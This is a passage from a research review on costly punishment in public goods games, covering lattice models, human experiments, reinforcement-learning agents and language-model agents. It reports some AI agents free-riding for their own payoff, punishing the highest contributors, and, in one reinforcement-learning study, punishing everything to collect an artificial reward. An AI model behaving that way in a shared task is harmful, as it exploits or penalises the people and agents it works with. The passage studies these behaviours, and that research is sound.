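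The result is weaker evidence against the lattice mechanism than it seems. A punishing cooperator on the lattice contributes and fines in the same round, but a player in this experiment could not cooperate with a neighbour while punishing them, so punishing was much closer to what a punishing defector does. The fine was also less effective for its cost than the ratio of 4 to 1 implies. Compared with defecting, punishing cost the player 2 more and the target 3 more, a ratio of 1.5 to 1.

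The success of the plain ring is also surprising. Switching from defection to cooperation cost a player 2 and gave the neighbour 4, so b/c was 2, the same as the number of neighbours. Cooperation should have declined under the rule that Rand and colleagues tested. Perhaps people with only two permanent neighbours return favours directly, whatever the rest of the network looks like.

### Heavier fines

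Li and colleagues tested only one level of fine and suggest that a heavier one might have worked. Two other studies bear on this.

*If Cooperation Is Likely Punish Mildly* (Jiang, Perc and Szolnoki, 2013) compared severe and mild fines that cost the punisher the same. It used the snowdrift game, in which a player does better by cooperating if the other player does not. Severe fines were clearly better only when conditions were so bad that players would hardly ever have cooperated without punishment. When cooperation was likely anyway, mild fines worked just as well and left players with higher average payoffs.

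Bond (2019), in *Low-cost, high-impact altruistic punishment promotes cooperation cascades in human social networks*, traced how cooperation spread from person to person in a series of laboratory games. Cooperation spread in every version of the games, but it reached further and lasted for more rounds when punishing someone took little from the punisher and a lot from the target.

On the lattice, heavier fines reduce cooperation when defectors do the punishing. Neither study reports this effect, though Jiang and colleagues found harm to payoffs. The effect could still occur among people and go unnoticed, because the usual measures do not separate defectors who punish from other punishers. In the data of Herrmann and colleagues, for example, fining someone who contributes nothing counts as punishing free-riding whether the punisher contributed 2 tokens or the full amount.

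### What carries over to software agents

Language-model agents need not copy the highest earner, so they are more like the Spanish students than players on a lattice. If they also respond mainly to what their neighbours did, fixed neighbours alone may not protect punishers. The b/c > k rule is still worth checking, since it predicted people's behaviour on rings fairly well.

Findings about people's motives are harder to apply to AI agents. People fine strangers partly out of anger, and some fine contributors out of revenge. An agent's readiness to do either depends on its training and instructions. Later sections cover how language models behave in versions of these games. The people in the Spanish experiment also varied widely, from those who almost never cooperated to those who almost always did. A thousand agents running on the same model may vary much less, so one bad tendency could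 affect all of them at once.

A platform can rule out direct retaliation by letting agents fine others only for low contributions. Hiding who imposed a fine is not enough, because players in Herrmann and colleagues' experiments did not know who had fined them and still took revenge on the people they thought most likely to have done it.

These experiments also keep the same people from the first round to the last, usually for an hour or two. Owners of software agents, by contrast, might replace the lowest earners with copies of the highest. That would work something like the lattice's copying rule, even if the agents never copied each other.

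## Reinforcement-learning agents that can fine one another

In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions, receives a reward after each one, and gradually favours those that have brought it the highest rewards. It does not need to know what rewards others receive. A lattice player can only copy a neighbour's strategy, whereas a learning agent can start contributing or stop fining regardless of what its neighbours do. The agents in this section are much simpler than language models, which developers also train partly by reinforcement learning.

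Many of the experiments use Q-learning. The agent keeps a table with an estimated value for each action in each situation it can recognise, for example "three neighbours cooperated". After acting, it moves its estimate for that action part of the way towards

reward + γ × (best estimate in the next situation),

where γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much future rewards count. The agent usually takes the action with the highest estimate and occasionally tries one at random. In deep Q-learning, a neural network replaces the table.

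### Clusters and free-riders without copying

Copying makes neighbours alike, and on the lattice this keeps cooperators who punish away from those who don't. Learning has no such built-in effect, though neighbours may learn the same behaviour because they face similar surroundings.

Second-order free-riding changes even more. Clusters protect punishers on a lattice from it, but a learning agent compares its own rewards from fining and not fining. Not fining immediately saves the agent the cost of imposing the fine, whatever its position in the network, so any punisher can independently learn to free-ride.

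Fining can still benefit the punisher if it leads the target to contribute more later. At r = 3.8, each extra contribution returns 0.76 to the punisher, far more than the 0.1 spent on a fine. But that return comes only after the target has adjusted its estimates, perhaps many rounds later, and the punisher has to connect it with the earlier fine. The other group members receive the same 0.76 without fining anyone.

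Local ties can help learners for a different reason. In *The Role of Network Topology and Opponent Information in Shaping Cooperation* (Son, Hailes and Musolesi, 2026), 32 deep Q-learning agents played a repeated two-player game with their network neighbours, without punishment. Each agent saw only its opponent's previous action. Against an opponent that always answers defection with defection, constant cooperation yields 20 in discounted rewards and constant defection yields −19.5. An agent with many neighbours seldom meets the same strategy twice in a row, so it has less chance to learn that cooperation yields more against such an opponent.

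On random networks where more than a fifth of all possible links existed, giving each agent about six neighbours or more, most runs ended in complete mutual defection. Defection also increased when the number of links stayed the same but shortcuts brought the agents closer together. Son and colleagues explain that when one agent starts defecting, its neighbours learn to defect, and then their neighbours do too. A behaviour can therefore spread through a network even if the agents don't copy one another.

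Whether cooperative learners form clusters seems to depend on what they can observe. According to *Dilution, Diffusion and Symbiosis in Spatial Prisoner's Dilemma with Reinforcement Learning* (2025), learners with little or no information about their surroundings cannot form clusters, which leaves cooperators open to invasion. In *Bottom-Up Reputation Promotes Cooperation with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025), agents learned to assign reputations to their neighbours, and clusters of cooperators formed while cooperation was still declining, then expanded. *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm* (Zheng, Ou and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 result in which neighbourhoods supported cooperation only when agents played and learned within overlapping local circles. This resembles the theory of interaction and copying networks.

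Zhao, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence of cooperation under punishment*, placed 10,000 Q-learning agents on a lattice, where each played a two-person game with its four neighbours. Cooperators had a 20 per cent probability of fining all their defecting neighbours. Without punishment, about 47 per cent of agents cooperated. When the cost of fining was low, cooperation rose smoothly with the size of the fine. At a cost of 0.4 per fine, cooperation stayed close to zero until the fine reached about 0.63, then jumped to a high level.

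Light fines were therefore worse than none, whereas in the lattice result with punishing defectors, very heavy fines are the harmful ones. This is probably because the rules here tied punishing to cooperating, so an agent could avoid the cost of punishing only by defecting.

Clusters of cooperators did matter in this experiment. Agents learned to cooperate when at least two of the five players in their neighbourhood, including themselves, had cooperated, and to defect otherwise. This allowed small clusters to survive and merge. Near the threshold, two runs with identical settings could end in opposite ways, depending on whether these clusters survived.

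### Agents that have to learn to punish

In *Investigating the Impact of Direct Punishment on the Emergence of Cooperation* (2023; journal version 2025), Dasgupta and Musolesi made punishment a separate choice. Five deep Q-learning agents played a repeated two-player game for 2,000 episodes of ten rounds. After each round, agents could punish their partner (direct punishment), or randomly chosen outsiders could punish the players (third-party punishment). Some populations had both kinds. Each punishment took 3 from the target and 10 from the punisher.

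In one version, an agent gave up 10 to punish a defector and got 7 back, for a net loss of 3. No population learned to punish or to cooperate. Reputation did not help, although punishing a defector raised an agent's public score and agents in some populations could choose partners by that score. In the other version, the punisher got 12 back, for a net gain of 2, and every population learned to cooperate.

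This is the clearest evidence that second-order free-riding persists when agents learn rather than copy. The profit from punishing solves the problem by removing the cost that free-riders would otherwise avoid. But enforcement then depends on having defectors to fine. Under direct punishment, agents fined less as defectors became scarcer, and cooperation levelled off below what third-party punishment achieved. Without partner selection, cooperation also fluctuated slightly as defection returned and punishment followed.

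Populations with both direct and third-party punishment cooperated most but earned the least reward. Third-party punishers never completely stopped fining cooperators, and having both kinds of punishment doubled the opportunities to do so. Direct punishment alone produced the highest total reward. Dasgupta and Musolesi did not place their agents on a fixed network, so the experiment cannot show whether having permanent neighbours would have made unprofitable punishment worth learning.

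### A lattice where the rules impose the fine

In *LMFPPO-UBP*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) returned to the public goods game on a lattice, with 40,000 players in overlapping groups of five. Under their "unbalanced punishment", a defector loses a fixed amount, p, for each of its four nearest neighbours that cooperates. If p is 0.5, a defector with four cooperating neighbours loses 2. The cooperators neither decide on the fine nor pay for it, so the model has no punishers and no second-order free-riders.

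The players learn by proximal policy optimisation, a method that makes actions more likely when they earn a higher reward than expected and limits the size of each update. Each player's inputs are its own last action, the number and the average of its cooperating neighbours, and the share of cooperators on the whole lattice. All players share one neural network, so an update from one player's rewards changes everyone's behaviour at once, as if each player could copy anyone in the population.

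Without fines, the learning agents began to cooperate only at a synergy factor of 5.0, the same threshold as in a large well-mixed population, so the lattice barely helped them cooperate. Lattice players who copy their neighbours can sustain some cooperation from 3.74.

Fines lowered the threshold, and much of the effect follows directly from the payoffs. Contributing to five groups costs a player 5 and returns r, a net loss of 5 − r. A player with two cooperating neighbours avoids a fine of 2p by contributing, so contributing raises its immediate payoff if r exceeds 5 − 2p.

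| Fine per cooperating neighbour (p) | 5 − 2p | Synergy factor at which cooperation emerged |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| 0.1 | 4.8 | 4.9 |
| 0.3 | 4.4 | 4.5 |
| 0.5 | 4.0 | 4.3 |
| 0.7 | 3.6 | 4.1 |

Training settings also affected cooperation. When Yang and colleagues raised the weight on random exploration from 0.01 to 0.1, cooperation held at a synergy factor of 4.5 without any fine. A fine of 0.3 produced about the same shift.

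Clusters appeared but do not seem to have been essential. At p = 0.5 and r = 4.5, cooperators took over the lattice within 30 iterations whether they started in one solid half, scattered at random, or absent. At r = 4.0, all three starts ended in universal defection. Yang and colleagues argue that the fine protects clusters because defectors at the edge have the most cooperating neighbours. But a defector on a straight border has only one cooperating neighbour and pays a quarter of the maximum fine. The study does not include a run with neighbours reshuffled every round, which would show how much clusters contribute.

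The comparison with other learning rules supports the same conclusion. At r = 4.3, starting with cooperators in one half and defectors in the other, cooperation settled at about 68 per cent among players who copied their neighbours, with cooperators in visible clusters, and at about 45 per cent among Q-learners. Among players with the shared network, it fell to zero without fines and rose to 100 per cent with them.

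With the heaviest fine, 1.1, cooperation was complete at a synergy factor of r = 3.0, absent at 3.1, and recovered at higher values. Yang and colleagues attribute the drop to excessive punishment, which they say traps the learning process. At both synergy factors, however, contributing raises a player's immediate payoff only if at least two neighbours cooperate. Universal contribution and universal defection can therefore both sustain themselves, and chance in training may decide between them. The drop also occurred as the synergy factor rose with the fine held constant, so it is not equivalent to the fall in cooperation that heavier fines cause on the copying lattice.

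### Adaptive punishment

In *Adaptive Punishment for Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games* (Tang, Kong and colleagues, 2026), agents again give up some of their own reward to fine others. Each agent first trains a network to predict which of another agent's actions would reduce its own reward most. It treats those actions as defections and fines the most harmful ones most heavily. It punishes every defection at first, but punishes less often if the target's defections don't decline over time.

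The agents learn whether to contribute, but the method itself decides when they punish. To see what fine this requires, take five agents who can each contribute 1, with r = 3. Let P be what an agent receives from the others' contributions, b what it expects to spend on punishing, and δ the fine that each of the other four imposes on a defector. The expected rewards are:

- contributing: P + 0.6 − 1 − b
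- defecting: P − 4δ − b

Learning shifts an agent towards contributing when the first line is larger, which requires 4δ > 0.4, or δ > 0.1. In the lattice models' notation, this is f > 0.4, meaning that the combined fine must exceed what an agent loses by contributing. The punishment cost b cancels out because the agent incurs it whether or not it contributes. An agent that could stop punishing would save b, but the method does not allow this.

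Tang and colleagues tested fines and costs from 0 to 1.4 in steps of 0.1. With a fine of 0.3 or more, the agents reached full cooperation at every cost. A fine of 0.2 was enough only for costs up to 0.4, although the calculation predicts that it would be enough at every cost. Tang and colleagues suggest that a high cost makes cooperation harder to learn when deterrence is weak.

No fine on this grid was heavy enough to reduce cooperation, even though agents that defected also fined other defectors, as punishing defectors do on the lattice. Heavy fines reduce the number of punishers on the lattice, but a learning agent that stops defecting under this method keeps punishing.

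The method also worked in four games where agents move around a small grid and can fine only those they see:

- In the Coin Game, two agents collect coins, and taking a coin of the other's colour costs the other 2 points.
- In the snowdrift game, any of four agents can clear snow at a cost of 4, which gives everybody 6.
- In the stag hunt, four agents can hunt hares alone for 1 point or cooperate to catch a stag for 10 shared points.
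- In the foraging game, some of the twelve agents can take forbidden berries, which permanently reduces the value of the ordinary ones.

The table shows the total reward from each game, leaving out fines and punishment costs.

| Game | Full method | Untrained defection predictor | Always punishing defections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin Game | 24.6 | 0.01 | 24.6 |
| Snowdrift | 119.6 | 31.8 | 119.5 |
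| Stag hunt | 19.0 | 0.01 | 19.0 |
| Foraging | 439.3 | 60.6 | 438.8 |

Punishing less often when punishment failed made almost no difference among agents that all used the method, because they soon stopped defecting. It did reduce losses against opponents programmed to defect forever. Recognising defection mattered far more. Agents with an untrained predictor aimed their fines badly and lost most of the reward.

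Tang and colleagues also gave standard learning agents a punishing action and let them learn how to use it. In the Coin Game, these agents failed to learn to punish effectively, as did agents with a separate punishment network trained to maximise the whole group's reward. This suggests that training for the group's reward is not enough to make punishment easy to learn.

### When agents punish everything

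One of the comparison methods gave agents an artificial reward for punishing in line with the group. In the Coin Game, both agents ended up punishing every action. They received the artificial reward but never learned to collect coins, and they earned very little from the game.

The method, called the Classifier Norm Model, comes from Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues (2021), in *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions*. Each agent learns from past punishments which behaviour the group disapproves of, and has a built-in motive to punish that behaviour. In the original tests, this reduced free-riding and raised rewards. (Tang and colleagues credit the method to Yaman, Leibo and colleagues (2022), in *The emergence of division of labor through decentralized social sanctioning*, where a shared table fixes every sanction and agents cannot decline to impose it.)

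Vinitsky and colleagues describe a bandwagon effect that magnifies patterns arising by chance early in training. This could explain the failure in the Coin Game. With only two agents, the group disapproves of whatever those two happen to punish. If both punish often at first, each learns that the group disapproves of almost everything, and punishing everything then earns the artificial reward.

If agents fine contributors as well as defectors, 4δ comes off both lines of the calculation above and cancels out, just as b does. Contributing is again worth 0.4 less than defecting, whatever the size of the fine. A lighter fine would reduce the waste but would not restore any reason to contribute. A very heavy fine that falls only on defectors is a different problem, because nobody pays it once everyone contributes.

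Dasgupta and Musolesi also rewarded their agents for punishing, but only when the target had defected. An agent that punished a cooperator lost the full 10. Agents under direct punishment often fined cooperators early in training and then learned to stop. They learned this because the environment determined who had defected, and the agents could not change that by agreeing with each other.

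## Language-model agents in groups: whether they punish and what it changes

A reinforcement-learning agent starts with no information about a game and learns over thousands of rounds which actions earn the most reward. A language model has already been trained on a great deal of text about fairness, free-riding and punishment, and it makes its first choice after being given a page of rules. It may therefore punish, or decline to, before it has any experience of what punishment achieves.

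In the experiments below, every agent can affect every other agent in its group, so punishers cannot protect themselves by clustering. The groups are small, with four to ten agents who play together throughout. A punisher can therefore earn back what it spent if the others contribute more in later rounds, as in the experiments with fixed groups of people.

### A choice between a group with fines and one without

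Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, had seven agents running on the same model play a 15-round game. Each round, every agent joined one of two groups, received 20 tokens and chose how many to put into its group's pool, which was multiplied by 1.6 and split equally among the group's members. In only one of the groups, members could then spend up to 20 more tokens on rewarding or punishing each other. Each token spent on a reward gave the recipient 1 token, and each token spent on punishment took away 3. Agents kept whatever they did not spend.

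If all seven agents join the same group, each contributed token returns only 0.23 tokens to its contributor, so an agent that holds back all 20 saves 15.4. If the other six each spend 1 token to punish it, it loses 18 tokens, more than it saved. If only five punish, it loses 15 and ends up 0.4 tokens better off than if it had contributed everything.

Agents saw what everyone had done over the last five rounds, but their ID numbers changed every round, so no agent could build a reputation or take revenge on a particular opponent. They could not send messages. The instructions explained the rules without suggesting a goal, so the agents had to decide whether to punish.

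The design follows an experiment with people, published in 2006 by Özgür Gürerk, Bernd Irlenbusch and Bettina Rockenbach. The top row of the table shows their results. Free-riding here means contributing 5 tokens or fewer.

| Players | Average contribution (of 20) | Joined the group with sanctions | Punishments per reward | Free-riding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 18.3 | 93% (final rounds) | 1.66 | near 0% (final rounds) |
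| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 100% | 0.06 | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 59% | 0.50 | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 98% | 0.05 | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 98% | 0.00 | 0% |
| o3-mini, high | 12.6 | 70% | 0.88 | 30% |
| o3-mini, medium | 11.1 | 100% | 0.71 | 0% |
| o3-mini, low | 9.3 | 43% | 0.22 | 7% |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 48% | 0.08 | 51% |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28% | 0.60 | 69% |

The last five rows are reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The settings for o3-mini control how much it reasons. The figures for o1-preview and for o3-mini on its high setting come from one run each, and the others are averages over five runs.

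The four ordinary models cooperated, and three of them almost always chose the group with sanctions. Once there, they mostly gave rewards. DeepSeek-V3 punished once for every 20 rewards, while people punished more often than they rewarded.

Several reasoning models free-rode. One o1-mini agent wrote that, with nothing to enforce cooperation, contributing 0 tokens would maximise its own payoff. Li and Shirado reported in 2025 that reasoning models free-ride more. But on its low and medium settings, o3-mini rarely free-rode and kept contributing about 10 tokens, whatever happened.

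These tests date from January to March 2025, and all nine configurations are far behind current models. The tests are better evidence of how widely models can differ under identical instructions than of what agents do today. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* summarises a newer benchmark, Affonso (2026), in which 25 models played 38 games and their cooperation rates also differed widely, by a factor of 48.

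### How much the agents punished

Agents' payoffs indicate roughly how much they punished, which a ratio of punishments to rewards does not show. A reward only moves a token from one agent to another, while a punishment token destroys four tokens, the one spent and the three removed. Without punishment, the average payoff per round would be 40 tokens plus 0.6 for each token contributed.

With the same contributions but no punishment, Llama-3.3-70B's agents would have earned 51.2 tokens each per round, but they earned 46.8. The 4.4-token difference corresponds to slightly more than one punishment token per agent per round. GPT-4o's agents lost only about 0.2 tokens to punishment. With o3-mini on its high setting, punishment destroyed about 10.6 tokens per agent per round, more than the 7.5 that contributions had added. Those agents ended up with 37.0 tokens a round, less than the 40 they would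 have had if nobody had contributed or punished.

Llama's agents did punish, but they rewarded far more. If the ratio in the table counts tokens, they must have spent most of their 20-token allowance on rewarding each other. The group loses nothing by this, since each agent gets back roughly what it gave. An individual agent could still have gained by keeping its tokens while the others went on rewarding it, but these agents didn't do that.

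GPT-4o contributed nearly 14 tokens a round with almost no punishment, so fines probably did not keep the ordinary models cooperating. Joining the group with sanctions was not enough to keep contributions high either, since o3-mini on its medium setting always joined it but contributed only 11 tokens a round. The experiment cannot measure the effect of sanctions, because the agents chose their own group and the one with sanctions was always available.

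Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues also used GPT-4o to sort the agents' written explanations by motive. Among the models that sustained cooperation, 35 per cent of explanations for rewards and punishments appealed to fairness or ethics, and 31 per cent mentioned avoiding retaliation or punishment. The concern about retaliation was largely misplaced, because a punished agent could not recognise its punisher in the next round. The explanations also may not reflect what produced the models' choices.

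### The same game with and without fines

*LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* offers a more direct comparison, because its agents played the same game with and without a punishment stage. The game used the same rules that Herrmann and colleagues used with people. Fixed groups of four played ten rounds, and each token spent on an anonymous fine took 3 tokens from the player being fined.

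The agents ran on Qwen 2.5, a family of open models, in sizes from 0.5 billion to 32 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts). The last column of the table gives the extra punishment an agent received for each extra token it contributed. A positive number means that high contributors received more punishment than low ones.

| Model size (billion parameters) | Final contribution without fines | Final contribution with fines | Change | Extra punishment per token contributed |
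|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 9.78 | 9.53 | −0.25 | 0.07 |
| 1.5 | 12.99 | 10.79 | −2.20 | 0.62 |
| 3 | 11.45 | 9.12 | −2.32 | −0.01 |
| 7 | 15.56 | 13.59 | −1.97 | 0.54 |
| 14 | 12.47 | 10.29 | −2.18 | 0.41 |
| 32 | 8.01 | 7.50 | −0.51 | −0.25 |

With people, adding fines raised final contributions by about 12 tokens, from 3.0 to 15.2. With the models, contributions fell slightly at every size.

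Part of the difference is that, without fines, people's contributions fall by about 0.9 tokens a round, while the models' contributions stayed flat or rose a little. Fines therefore had no decline to prevent among the models. They could still have raised contributions, though, since the largest model was contributing only 8 of its 20 tokens.

#### Whom the models punished

At three of the six model sizes, agents punished high contributors more than low ones. With the 1.5-billion-parameter model, an agent that contributed 10 tokens more than another received about 6 more units of punishment. This pattern, called antisocial punishment, gives agents a reason to contribute less. At two other sizes, punishment was nearly unrelated to contributions. Only the 32-billion-parameter model punished low contributors more, and its contributions did not rise either.

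Revenge explains some antisocial punishment among people, but apparently not among these agents. How much punishment an agent received in one round had almost no relation to how much it handed out in the next. With the 1.5- and 14-billion-parameter models, the bias against high contributors was even stronger in the first round, when no agent had yet been punished. The models may simply target whoever stands out by contributing most, though this does not fit the 7-billion-parameter model, which punished low contributors more in the first round and high contributors more over the whole game.

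#### How far to trust the result

Changing one word in the instructions could move contributions further than adding the whole punishment stage. In further runs, the instructions called the same sanction a "punishment", a "deduction", a "fee" or "points". No label consistently produced the highest contributions. With the 14-billion-parameter model, final contributions ranged from 5.9 tokens for "points" to 10.7 for "punishment". With the 7-billion-parameter model, they reached 16.0 for "fee", slightly more than without any fines. The results show that fines failed to help these models cooperate, but they are weak evidence that fines harmed cooperation.

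Some intended punishment was also never recorded. Agents answered in text, and a program extracted the number of points for each target, recording a zero when it could not find a number. Some agents who should have lost tokens therefore presumably kept them, which weakened the deterrent. The missing numbers could also have affected the figures on targeting, although the paper treats these as largely unaffected. Zeros scattered at random would pull the figures towards zero, and if failures were more common for some targets than others, they could distort the pattern in either direction.

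The smaller models may also have been unable to play the game properly. When told that the other members were contributing 10 tokens more, the 1.5-billion-parameter model raised its own contribution by only 1 or 2 tokens, while the 32-billion-parameter model raised its contribution by 5 to 7, much as people do. An agent that barely reacts to what others contribute is unlikely to react sensibly to a fine.

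### A larger model that contributes when fines are possible

Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026), in *Avalon-M1*, obtained nearly the opposite result with a much larger and more recent model, Avalon-M1-Mini, which has 120 billion parameters and uses 12 billion at a time. Its developers trained it to work in teams, in which one agent acts as chief executive and hires up to eight specialists. All the agents run on the same model and receive the same reward for the team's result.

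The developers saved versions of the model during training and tested them in a public goods game that was not part of that training. Without punishment, contributions varied enormously from one version to another:

| Training step | Contributions without punishment | Contributions with punishment |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | about 50% | 94–97% |
| 100 | 81% | 94–97% |
| 150 | 31% | 94–97% |
| 186–200 | 50–53% | 94–97% |

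Every version started the game generously, but in the later ones contributions fell from round to round. From step 150 onwards, nobody contributed in the final round of 71 per cent of the games without punishment, compared with 23 per cent at step 100. People's contributions also fall over repeated rounds when there are no fines. Punishment raised contributions by about 15 percentage points at step 100 and by about 65 at step 150.

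By step 50 of training, the model was already willing to contribute when punishment was possible, and this willingness showed no trend in later measurements. Training on a shared reward changed behavior much more when punishment was unavailable than when it was available.

Contributions this high leave very little to punish, so the possibility of punishment may by itself explain most of the cooperation. An agent that reads the rules can work out beforehand that defecting might lower its payoff. On the lattice, a fine affects cooperation only by lowering the payoff of a player who has already defected. It is also unclear whether these agents would give up some of their own payoff to punish, since punishers and second-order free-riders look the same when everyone contributes. Adding one agent that always defects would show which agents punish.

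Other tests of the same model suggest that its agents are not especially eager to enforce rules. In a shared fishery, they could report others to an authority but never did, though they had little reason to, since they asked for no more than 1.06 times the sustainable quota. In a stag hunt, eight agents each chose between a small guaranteed payoff and a larger one that required at least six of them to cooperate. The share that cooperated fell from 98 to 56 per cent during training, and the agents increasingly mentioned the safety of the guaranteed payoff. Zarov and colleagues conclude that cooperation lasts when something enforces it or when it pays off within the game, and declines when it depends on trust.

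Avalon-M1-Mini differs from the Qwen models in size, generation and training, so we cannot tell which of these explains the different response to fines. The Avalon result is more relevant to capable agents, but it comes from a single model whose developers trained it for teamwork.

### When more contributions leave everyone poorer

Contributions can rise while the group's income falls, as happened in some of the experiments with people. Madmoun and Lahlou (2025) observed this among language models in *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents*. Each group of four different models (Mixtral-8x22B, Qwen2.5-72B, Llama-3.3-70B and DeepSeek-V3) played ten rounds of a public goods game with punishment. In some groups, agents could also send one-word messages.

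| Synergy factor | Messages | Contributions | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 | no | 48% | 184.4 |
| 1.6 | yes | 71% | 127.5 |
| 4.0 | no | 55% | 457.9 |
| 4.0 | yes | 100% | 480.0 |

At a synergy factor of 1.6, every contributed token increases the group's income, so the drop of 57 tokens can only come from punishment. Punishing cost 1 token and removed 3, so each agent in the groups with messages must have spent at least 14 more tokens on punishment over the ten rounds. Madmoun and Lahlou explain that agents who signalled a willingness to cooperate became targets for exploitation and punishment.

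Messages worked well at a synergy factor of 4, but that factor removes the dilemma in a group of four, so the agents only had to coordinate.

#### Advice from earlier games

In a separate experiment, some of the agents first played shorter games, several of which rewarded defection. Another model, Claude Opus 4.1, then wrote strategic lessons from the records of those games, and the program added them to the agents' instructions for the game with punishment. Agents with the full lessons averaged 154 tokens, compared with 212 for agents who had played no earlier games. Agents whose lessons contained only bland advice, such as to consider the options carefully, averaged 251 after the same earlier games.

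(Small differences in these payoffs mean little. Agents with neither messages nor lessons earned 184 tokens in one experiment and 212 in the other.)

Many agents concluded from the lessons that others would inevitably defect, so some defected from the first round. The lessons could also encourage punishment. One agent decided to punish a member who had contributed 10 tokens when the others had contributed between 12 and 15, citing an earlier lesson that immediate punishment is crucial for sustaining cooperation. The agent chose whom to punish, but its reason for punishing came partly from its instructions.

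Among real agents, an owner who passes notes from one agent to the next can spread a habit of punishing or defecting without anyone comparing payoffs. The copying formula in the lattice models does not describe that process.

### Punishment written into the instructions

In the experiments described so far, agents could choose whether to punish. Warnakulasuriya, Dissanayake and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Cooperation in LLM-Agent Societies*, instead told their agents when to punish. Eight agents running on Llama 3 70B met for meals in two groups of four and split the bill equally. Ordering the cheap meal counted as cooperation, and ordering the expensive one as defection, since the others paid most of the extra cost.

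Each agent's instructions gave it one of four strategies from a mathematical model by Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson (1992). Plain cooperators cooperate but don't punish, while punishing cooperators also punish defectors. Moralists are punishing cooperators that also punish agents who fail to punish. Reluctant cooperators defect until someone punishes them and cooperate from then on, without punishing others.

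The agents followed these instructions every time. Their invented personalities, such as a morning runner who needs nutritious food, made no difference. The result shows that a language model can follow a fairly complicated punishment rule, including punishing non-punishers, but not that it would punish without being told to.

The program also set each agent's next strategy instead of letting the agent choose. After each meal, it compared the agent's payoff with that of a randomly chosen agent from either group and applied the copying formula from the lattice models, with K = 1. Strategies therefore spread much as they do in a small well-mixed population.

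#### Fines of three and six times the cost

Warnakulasuriya and colleagues compared a fine of three times the punisher's cost with one of six times the cost. In a third version, they left both the fine and the cost to the model. They ran each version once with each of two starting mixtures, for ten rounds per run.

| Starting mixture | Amounts left to the model | 3 to 1 | 6 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
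| 3 moralists, 2 punishing cooperators, 1 plain cooperator, 2 reluctant cooperators | reluctant cooperators take over | moralists and punishing cooperators remain | only moralists remain |
| 2 moralists, 2 punishing cooperators, 1 plain cooperator, 3 reluctant cooperators | reluctant cooperators take over | only moralists remain | moralists and punishing cooperators remain |

Doubling the fine made no visible difference to cooperation, because only strategies that always cooperate survived at either ratio. Chance probably determined whether the punishing cooperators survived alongside the moralists, since the two earn the same once nobody is left to punish.

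The copying formula explains why the heavier fine could add so little. Suppose two punishers share a table with one defector. At 3 to 1, the defector loses 6 and each punisher loses 1. Leaving aside what they gain from the meal, the punishers are 5 ahead, and the defector copies one of them with a probability of 99.3 per cent. At 6 to 1, the lead grows to 11, but the probability rises by less than one percentage point.

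When the model set the amounts itself, reluctant cooperators took over in both runs, in one of them by the second round. Warnakulasuriya and colleagues suggest that the model chose fines too small to offset what defectors gained. That would fit the experiment by Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues, in which ordinary models punished mildly, but two runs are very little evidence. Reluctant cooperators cooperate after their first punishment, so their takeover does not mean that everyone kept defecting.

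As in the experiments with people, ten rounds are too few for second-order free-riders to displace punishers. Each mixture also started with only one plain cooperator, and moralists punished it. The experiment also could not have reproduced the harm that heavy fines cause on the lattice, because every strategy that punished also cooperated.

### Severity when agents decide for themselves

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues varied the fine for agents that could choose whether to punish, but they tested only two models, with one run per setting.

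| What one punishment costs and removes | Llama-3.3-70B contributes | o1-mini contributes |
|---|---|---|
| costs 1, removes 3 (main experiment) | 18.7 | 5.4 |
| costs 1, removes 1 | 18.8 | 6.1 |
| costs 3, removes 3 | 18.5 | 3.3 |

Llama-3.3-70B contributed almost the same amount each time, as one would expect if fines had little to do with its cooperation. The apparent fall in o1-mini's contributions under costly punishment cannot show an effect of the fine, because it rests on differences of one or two tokens between single runs of an erratic model. o1-mini contributed only 1.4 tokens when the synergy factor rose to 2.5, which should have made contributing more attractive. Its rate of free-riding also fell from 69 to 46 per cent when the instructions described the game as a community project, although the rules were the same.

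*The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (Gupta, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) tested many more fine sizes, but its agents followed fixed rules and used no language model. Ten agents fished in a shared lake whose stock regrew after each round. A run ended when the stock collapsed or the first agent starved. Fines ranged from 2 to 18, and the study ran each combination of fine and growth rate 100 times. When the fish regrew at a moderate rate, heavier fines generally helped the group survive longer, but the improvement was not steady. Switching punishment off after 15 rounds made the stock collapse sooner.

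The listed cost of punishing in these simulations was zero, so the results say nothing about whether agents would pay for heavier fines.

Gupta and colleagues then replaced the fixed rules with language models, which could choose whether to punish. In each round, the instructions gave the size of the fine and the cost of imposing it, and the agent could name one villager to punish, or none. The researchers raised the idea of punishment themselves, by including in the instructions the question of whether to punish those who had violated the community's policy. They varied the model, the growth rate and the agents' initial attitudes, but not the size of the fine.

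Where fish regrew quickly, groups running on DeepSeek-R1 often lasted the full 50 rounds, while groups running on GPT-4o or Claude Sonnet 4 lasted about 30. The agents proposed and voted on a shared policy, written in ordinary language. By round 50, a policy from a DeepSeek-R1 group called for a strict range of fishing effort "with penalties", while one from a GPT-4o group still only encouraged everyone to hold back. Penalties are unlikely to explain why the DeepSeek-R1 group lasted so long, because its policies at rounds 10, 20, 30 and 40 did not mention them.

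Agreeing on a policy seems to have helped more than learning from others' results. Groups lasted 16 rounds on average when agents could do neither, 18 when they could only learn from others' results, and 27 when they could only vote on a policy. None of these comparisons isolates punishment, but a shared policy may help there too, because every agent would know what counts as a violation. The agents in the Qwen experiment had no such agreement, and at half of the model sizes they directed more of their fines at the highest contributors.

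## Language-model agents on networks: whether local ties help

In the experiments with language models described so far, every agent could affect every other agent in its group. Other researchers have given each agent a limited set of partners, as on the lattice. Only one of their studies comes close to testing costly punishment under these conditions, by simulating a market in which agents can pay to fine cheats. The others leave out punishment but test whether fixed partners help language models cooperate.

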